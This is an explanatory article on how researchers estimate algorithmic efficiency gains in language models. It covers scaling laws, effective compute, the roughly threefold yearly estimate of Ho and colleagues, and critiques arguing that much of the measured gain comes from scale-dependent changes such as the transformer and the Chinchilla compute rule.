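# Algorithmic efficiency progress in language models before and after 2022

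## What is algorithmic efficiency, and how is it told apart from more computing?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can improve because its developer used more computing or because the developer found a way to do more with the same amount, such as a new network design or better-chosen training text. Most leading models have improved in both ways at once, so separating the two contributions takes some care. Researchers usually call the gain from better methods "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), because he suspects that most of the gain comes from better data.

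### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds a huge body of text through the network as tokens, each a short word or part of a word. At every point in the text, the network gives a probability for each token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable.

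A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes it for conversation and particular tasks. OpenAI described one method when it announced ChatGPT in November 2022. Human trainers ranked alternative replies, OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushed the chatbot towards replies with high scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from making pretraining bigger.

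Researchers measure success in pretraining by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, and a model that always gave it one in four would have a loss of about 1.39.

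Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating the total. Running one token through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

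### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues' main result was that the loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, meaning that each doubling of a given input cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, attributes the law's influence to the fact that developers can use small, cheap runs to predict the result of a very expensive one.

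Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the law in a form that many later estimates of efficiency use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by finite training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

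Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any additional compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that the new rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the day. This is one of the clearest examples of an efficiency gain, because total compute stayed the same and only its division between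 model size and text changed.

Every estimate made with scaling laws is subject to their limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that overall loss can fall smoothly with scale while results on single tasks may climb steadily, level off or get worse. A rate of progress measured at a fixed loss may therefore differ from one measured at a fixed benchmark score.

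### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Ho and colleagues define one method as twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. If a result takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and a year later a better method reaches it with a third of that, efficiency has tripled. The halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half, is then 12 × ln 2 / ln 3 months, or about seven and a half months.

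However, developers rarely use the saving to reduce their total compute. Suppose the compute budget also grows fourfold over the year, to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with the new method then achieves what would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a chosen older method, has grown twelvefold. Because the threefold efficiency gain and the fourfold budget increase multiply, dividing the growth between them requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Algorithms account for ln 3 / ln 12, or about 44%, of the growth, and the larger budget accounts for the other 56%.

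These figures are close to real ones. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew roughly threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use yearly factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute.

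The idea goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI. They asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more data and parameters and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". The compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency about 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. Nobody in 2012 trained a model that large, so researchers have to estimate the compute it would have needed. They either train a range of smaller models with the old method and extrapolate the scaling law, or fit a statistical model to many published results.

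For a single improvement the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train one with the same compute and with the improvement, and measure again.
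3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. This number is specific to the benchmark used to measure it. Teaching a model to use a calculator may greatly improve its arithmetic without improving its translation, while more training compute tends to improve performance across tasks.

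Algorithmic efficiency is measured indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after economists account for labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is usually estimated as the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, so an error in the compute figures makes progress look faster or slower than it was. The usual model also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. This assumption fails for scale-dependent innovations, which are methods whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run.

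### Operations, chips and prices

When AI is reported to have become ten times cheaper, the drop can combine four changes. A better method may need fewer operations. Engineers may keep their chips busier, since a chip that waits for data runs well below its rated speed. Chip makers may offer more operations per dollar. Companies that sell computing, or the use of a model, may cut their prices to win customers. All four can lower the cost in dollars, but only the first shows up as efficiency in a FLOP count, because it reduces the number of operations.

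The price of training a model can fall much further than the amount of computation it needs. Hernandez and Brown looked at the cost of training an image classifier to the standard of ResNet-50, a well-known network. In a public contest, the price fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed to reach the same standard had fallen about tenfold over four years. Cheaper cloud services and better use of chips contributed notably to the drop in price.

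In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 for about $43,000. Nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) roughly splits the 600 into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making better use of the hardware, and 8 from better data. These are guesses, but they show how much the rate of progress depends on what counts as algorithmic efficiency. The total cost fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. Counting only algorithms and data, the fall is 1.7-fold a year, and counting algorithms alone, it is less than 1.3-fold.

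Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their rated speed, buys many more, and finds that the larger cluster manages only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. This takes real work and could be called a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who estimates the company's compute from its number of chips and a usual rate of 60% has already included it. Multiplying that estimate by 1.5 would overstate effective compute. The price of using a finished model is an even less direct measure of training efficiency, because it also depends on the cost of running the model and on competition between sellers.

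### The frontier and those who catch up

Progress can mean either frontier progress or catch-up progress. Frontier progress is improvement in the methods behind the most capable models of the day. Catch-up progress is the fall in the resources needed to match an ability that an earlier model had already reached. Aaron Scher builds on this distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates the rate of catch-up progress and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

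Catch-up progress is easier to observe than progress at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the interest in neural networks in 2012. They could measure this gain because both older and newer methods had been trained to that level of performance. When a new method is the first to reach a capability, no one has trained the older method at the size it would have needed, so a very large gain can go unmeasured. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an earlier game-playing system, if scaled up, might have needed at least a thousand times the compute of AlphaGo to play Go as well.

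Followers can be expected to move faster than leaders because they know that the thing can be done and can use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anson Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the older model BERT for about 3% of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation of this kind reduces the compute needed for an existing ability but does little to extend what the best models can do. Similarly, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute and finds that developers' own techniques matter more for fitting abilities into smaller, cheaper models.

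According to Ho's February 2026 guide, published estimates suggest that pretraining efficiency improves several-fold a year, but their error ranges run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. An estimate requires a model's training compute, its release date and a lasting measure of its ability. Companies often do not publish the compute, and models soon reach the top of the benchmarks. For post-training, there is too little public data to estimate a trend. Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% probability that the figure is between 2 and 50.

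### Why 2022 is the dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and language models became a mass product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that by early 2026 almost a billion people used general-purpose AI and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in its infrastructure. If competition changed how fast researchers find better methods, the change should appear after ChatGPT's release. That date is only an approximate dividing line, because some of the methods behind the first competing products were developed before the competition began. ChatGPT grew out of a model that finished training in early 2022, and Hoffmann and colleagues published their result that March.

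A faster pace after 2022 would not by itself show that competition was the cause. Training runs kept growing, and some innovations save more compute at larger scale, so larger runs raise measured efficiency even without new ideas. Ho and colleagues point out that developers have tended to introduce better algorithms and larger scale together, which makes their effects hard to separate even with a decade of data. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the same years and might have arrived without competition. The measure of progress also changed from loss on fixed collections of text to benchmark scores, and developers can train for a benchmark.

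An unchanged pace would also be hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown cite research on computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI are also getting harder to find, the money and people that competition brought in may have kept the pace from slowing.

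## Where does the estimate of a threefold yearly gain come from?

The figure of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Aaron Scher, writing for MIRI, calls it the canonical paper on algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues fitted one equation to the published results of a few hundred language models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pretraining and has a wide margin of error.

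### Earlier estimates for image recognition

Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain by training open-source versions of well-known image classifiers, old and new, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counting the operations. They estimated that the number of operations needed halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The most efficient of the newer networks needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half the operations per pass. The result was sensitive to small choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. Its developers had trained it for 90 passes, but it was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. Counting only those 62 passes would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold.

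Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that Hernandez and Brown's rate depends on the accuracy target. Newer methods seem to have saved little compute if an old network can reach the target with slightly more, but they get credit for nearly all the progress if the target is so hard that an old network may not reach it with any realistic amount of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the rate could vary about tenfold with the choice of target. They instead fitted a single equation to many published classifiers, in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. They found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Both studies cover image classifiers on the same benchmark from 2012 onwards, so the drop in halving time from 16 months to nine is probably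 due more to the change of method than to faster progress.

### How Ho and colleagues estimated the rate

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, adapted this approach to language. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. For each model they needed the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on a standard collection of text. All four were available for 231 models, and the main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of 8, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The three text collections were WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn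 Treebank.

Their equation starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. They added the assumption that better methods make each parameter and each token of training text count for more, by a constant percentage every year. The terms for model size and for training text then both shrink over time, even if N and D stay the same:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the two terms shrink. For a fixed loss, the number of parameters can therefore fall at a rate of a/α a year and the amount of text at a rate of b/β. Since compute is about 6ND, its rate of decline is the sum of the two:

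halving time in years = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

In the first version of the paper, the fitted values were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The two rates are then about 0.06 and 0.90, and the halving time is ln 2 / 0.96 years, or 8.7 months. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of their data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, and 95% of the estimates lay between 4.5 and 14.3 months. A halving time of 8.4 months means a yearly gain of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7-fold, and the 95% interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

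Taken literally, these values mean that almost all the gain came from using text more efficiently, and hardly any from using parameters more efficiently. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho puts little weight on this split because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it. The total varied less across resamples, because those that gave a higher value for one rate tended to give a lower value for the other. The equation also cannot distinguish between gains from methods that learn more from the same text and gains from better text.

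### How firm is the figure?

The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference has revised numbers. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of their equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant now gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the pooled results of the variants gave 7.5 months. They round this to "approximately every 8 months" in the abstract.

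| Estimate | Halving time in months | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, published, preferred variant | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9-fold (2.1 to 12) |
| Ho and colleagues, published, pooled variants | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0-fold (1.4 to about 130) |

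"Threefold a year" thus fairly summarises the middle of the range, but the ends are less reliable. The researchers were sceptical of the very short halving times, and they describe the pooled range as a 95% interval in one part of the published text and a 90% interval in another.

A simpler check is to find later models that matched an older one and compare their compute directly. In the published version, this gave slower rates. The compute needed to match the language model Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, a yearly gain of about 2-fold. For another model, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold. The first version used a different set of older models and gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months. Each comparison includes only a handful of models, so the choice of reference model matters a great deal, as Erdil and Besiroglu had warned.

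A more basic problem is that the equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the estimate. If developers with better methods need less training text and so use less, models trained on little text will do surprisingly well, and the fit will understate how much additional text helps. It will then attribute some of the improvement from more text to the passage of time, and so overestimate progress. If the best developers instead use the most text, the fit will underestimate progress. In a simulation where efficiency grew by 45% a year, the usual method gave 93% when developers with better methods used less text and 16.5% when they used more.

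One comparison suggests that the estimate is too high. In experiments where the method stays the same, researchers have estimated β at about 0.37, against 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that the rate could be about nine times too high, which would stretch an eight-month halving time to six years. However, he stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues' own explanation is that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and that over much of that range it is hard to tell a steep scaling law from a shallow one. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still thinks several-fold yearly progress is likely, partly because different approaches point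 to it.

### What can the paper show about a change of pace?

We can learn very little from the threefold estimate about the period after ChatGPT. The main equation has one constant rate, so any speed-up is averaged into the whole period. Ho and colleagues tested for a change by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but usually only slightly, and the difference was large only for 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that their data could not rule out a smaller one.

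Even the 2017 result may be partly an artefact, because data from before that year are sparse. Around 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, developers also began to use parts of words as tokens instead of whole words. This change alone lowered perplexity by about 30% in one older network, so Ho and colleagues caution that the switch may exaggerate the progress of those years.

Ho and colleagues did not test a cutoff at the end of 2022, and they had too little data to do so. The latest models in their data date from the first half of 2023, at most seven months after ChatGPT's release. Their method also requires knowing a model's number of parameters and amount of training text, which companies often don't disclose. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, they could refer only to rumours about its design. Most of the models they analysed used less than a thousandth of the roughly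 10²⁵ FLOP they gave for the frontier. Their estimate is therefore best treated as a baseline from published research before the commercial race.

The paper also estimates how much of the improvement in prediction came from better algorithms and how much from scale. The value of a better algorithm depends on the size of the model, and vice versa, so the researchers averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have been made (its Shapley value). Larger models and more training text account for 60–95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5–40%. The share due to algorithms fell from about 44% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 7% of the improvement between a 2018 model and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

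Epoch AI's summary of the paper attributes the decline in this share to compute scaling, which accelerated around 2018. The share could therefore fall without a slowdown in research. The test with a 2018 cutoff supports this explanation, since it shows slightly faster algorithmic progress afterwards.

A single innovation could match a year or more of average progress. The largest was the transformer, a network design introduced by Google researchers in 2017 and used in nearly all leading language models since. Most earlier models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer improved models as much as using 9.6 times the compute at frontier scale (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of progress. Epoch AI estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and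 training text was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress. Because gains are this uneven, a constant yearly rate is only an approximation, and a few years of data could show an acceleration just because they include one large discovery.

### Do the similar figures measure the same thing?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence that two other estimates roughly agree with the eight-month halving time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of six months. A study of falling prices found about threefold, or seven and a half months. The price study concerns the cost of running a finished model, while Amodei's guess and the eight-month figure concern training, and there is no particular reason for the two to improve at the same speed.

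Byrnes accepts the price-based figure and attributes it mainly to distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should raise efficiency only once. Byrnes replied that the large models used as teachers keep improving, so a small model of a given size also improves with each generation, and an even smaller one can match last year's performance.

He is more doubtful about the training figures, because he cannot find enough improvements to account for them. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm after the transformer arrived have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Adapting software to particular chips takes constant work, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot run faster than its rated speed. He considers methods for handling longer texts important but has no estimate of their effect. A rough calculation by Ho and colleagues suggests that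 longer texts lowered the loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

Byrnes, who relies on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, uses a thought experiment to explain how Ho and colleagues could have measured a threefold yearly gain. Suppose the transformer is five times as efficient as a recurrent network at the size of 2018's models, and fifty times as efficient at the size of 2025's. Developers switch to it in 2018, then only build larger models until 2025. Their advantage over the old design grows tenfold in those seven years. An analyst who assumes that a method saves the same factor at every size will record this as algorithmic progress of about 1.4-fold a year, although nobody has improved the algorithm since 2018.

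One commenter doubted that the equation would go wrong in this way. The data include many models trained at different times after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. Byrnes answered that he was not accusing the researchers of a mistake, only pointing out that their result is easy to misunderstand.

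The main equation applies one rate to recurrent networks and transformers together, and date and compute rise together in the data. The commenter's argument would be strong if the fit covered only transformers. Ho and colleagues also tried variants that let the slope of the scaling law change, and these predicted unseen models almost as well as the preferred one. The data therefore cannot establish whether new methods reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor or by one that grows with scale. Leaving out the transformers did not help, because the estimate then became too noisy to be statistically significant.

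Byrnes and Ho also disagree about data. Byrnes doubts that better training text explains much of this estimate, because the estimate rests on perplexity, which he thinks better text improves only slightly. But the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives an example of a large improvement. In a copy of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, without enlarging the training set, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That is a fall of about a third. Ho and colleagues equate a year of algorithmic progress with a fall of around 10%. They expect this kind of data difference to be a problem for only a small number of their models, but its effect on those is large.

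The choice of test matters even more when researchers compare modern models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the older model Llama 2 would probably beat the newer Qwen3 at predicting obscure internet forum posts from 2008. Few people would consider that ability important. Replacing such posts in the training data with textbooks and worked problems can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores, while its predictions of ordinary web text improve less or get worse.

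A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed what share of their chips' rated speed large training runs had reached. The share was 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for a system called MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, which suggests that engineers have mostly been working to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grow. Byrnes revised his essay accordingly.

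The same reader objected that Gundlach's group had tested only six of the more than 40 innovations the field had produced. Many of the others came from recent Chinese models, and the reader estimated that one of the untested innovations, a training procedure called Muon, gives about a twofold gain. A member of the group replied that their study, like Ho and colleagues', stops in the first half of 2023, so neither could have captured these later methods, which the group considers important.

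The reader also pointed out that Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, using about a tenth of their compute. The reader saw this as evidence of better methods, but Byrnes thought data could explain it just as well, since Gopher's training set included about 20 times as much text from books. Under either explanation, this is the kind of difference between developers that Whitfill warned about, and an equation in which efficiency depends only on the date can't account for it.

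Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes's decision not to count reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain, arguing that the training saves compute if it lets a small model match a larger one without it. The commenter added that perplexity can no longer track progress, because developers now improve their models through post-training, which does not lower perplexity. This is a serious problem for comparing progress before and after 2022, because extending Ho and colleagues' series with the same measure would leave out a growing part of developers' work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead and finds rates that are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Some of the difference may come from the change of measure.

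The commenters also disagreed about whether the pace had changed. Several pointed out that Amodei's fourfold figure was a guess about the present rate, and that he believed progress had sped up. Byrnes said he would be surprised if it were much faster than in 2020, when more of the easy improvements were still available. One reader replied that far more people now work on the problem, and another, who had studied catch-up progress, thought a considerable acceleration plausible. Amodei's comparison does not settle the disagreement, because his baseline of 1.68-fold a year is Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers. The apparent rise to fourfold therefore also reflects a change of subject and method.

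## Do the gains come from new ideas or from larger training runs?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence for Byrnes's thought experiment, in which a single switch to the transformer keeps producing measured progress for years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that they derive from Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023. They rebuilt old and new language models at small scale and trained them under similar conditions. At that scale, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. They attribute most of the remainder to the transformer and Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute, both of which came before ChatGPT and save more compute in larger training runs.

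### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced single components with older ones, and retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) each time. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

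Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input, made training 1.17 times as efficient. Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of the tokens, made training 1.44 times as efficient as it was with the transformer's original method. Different schedules for changing the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference. The two larger gains came from rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it, which made training 1.87 times as efficient, and from replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a more elaborate rule for adjusting parameters, which made it about 1.7 times as efficient.

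These gains do not simply multiply. The researchers also built a "retro" transformer by changing four components back at once to resemble the original design. The single tests predicted that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. When an old component fits badly with the modern ones around it, the component it replaced looks more valuable than it was. Combining gains from separate ablations will therefore overestimate progress. Published claims are also biased, since the paper that introduces a method usually reports a larger gain than later papers that include it only for comparison.

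Some innovations were too hard to test at this size. For mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, the group relied on other studies' estimate of about a twofold gain. They left tokenisers out of the total because the evidence was too uncertain, and did not test better training data. Even with a generous allowance for innovations outside their experiments, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

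### From LSTM networks to the transformer

Before the transformer, the usual recurrent network was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the excess above it. With ten times the compute, the excess fell by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. This means the excess is proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute.

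On a logarithmic chart these are two straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them widens as compute grows. Setting the two formulas equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer. The transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so it grows about sixfold each time C, the transformer's compute, increases a hundredfold. The table starts from a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is close to what the researchers measured.

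| Training compute of the modern transformer (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the retro transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 | about 1.3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 36 | about 1.3 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 | about 1.3 |
| 10²¹ | 1,300 | about 1.3 |
| 10²³ | 7,800 | about 1.3 |

The modern transformer has the same design in every row. The efficiency of each year's largest model therefore rises relative to an LSTM for as long as training runs keep growing, but does not change relative to the retro transformer. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, these models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary modern transformer.

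The last three rows are extrapolations. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Within that range, the widening gap was measured directly. The LSTM needed six to eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The constant third column is a simplification. The fitted exponent is 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, and even that small difference, if it persisted, would roughly double the gap between them over the eight orders of magnitude in the table.

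### From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, assuming the latter's scaling law is correct. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer following the Kaplan rule would train a model of about 220 billion parameters on about 75 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.12. The best division under the scaling law is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.00. A developer who divided compute optimally could reach a loss of 2.12 with about a seventh of the compute.

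The mistake matters much less in smaller runs. The same formulas give a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.4-fold at 10²² FLOP, but nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, well above Ho and colleagues' figure of two- to fourfold. Later research attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error partly to the small size of their models and partly to technical choices, such as not counting some parameters.

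In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required a costly series of big runs. This may be why the correction took two years. If so, growth in compute both made the error worth correcting and made possible the experiments that exposed it. But that growth happened before 2022, so the race that followed ChatGPT didn't cause it.

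### How much of the total is extrapolation?

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the size of notable models in each year. For 2017 to 2025, they calculated a 21,400-fold gain over an LSTM. Switching to a transformer, with compute divided between model size and data by the Kaplan rule, contributes 846-fold, and the Chinchilla correction contributes nearly tenfold. That leaves about 2.5-fold for everything else. In logarithmic terms, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total. The 2025 figure assumes training runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which follows the trend among notable models. The largest models had already passed that size by 2023, and the calculated gain would be higher for larger runs.

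In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. The sensitivity analysis in the latest version of the paper starts from a lower total of 3,360-fold. Over eleven years, Gundlach and colleagues' two totals work out to 2.2-fold and 2.1-fold a year, so the revision barely changes the annual rate. But it raises the unexplained part of Ho and colleagues' figure from about 3-fold to 6.5-fold. Better data, better tokenisers and many small innovations could account for this remainder.

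All these totals depend heavily on the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer. When the researchers changed that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold (1.8-fold a year) to 35,860-fold (2.6-fold a year). When they instead kept the coefficient of the power law fixed, which also changes the predicted loss within the range they had tested, the total ranged from 17-fold to more than two million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the measured progress in every case, so their share of the progress is a much firmer result than the total.

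The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years working out how to train large transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of the network during training, cut the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap with the transformer or even change the slope. They also left out LSTM designs from after 2018, so the comparison uses an older design that most of the field has stopped working on.

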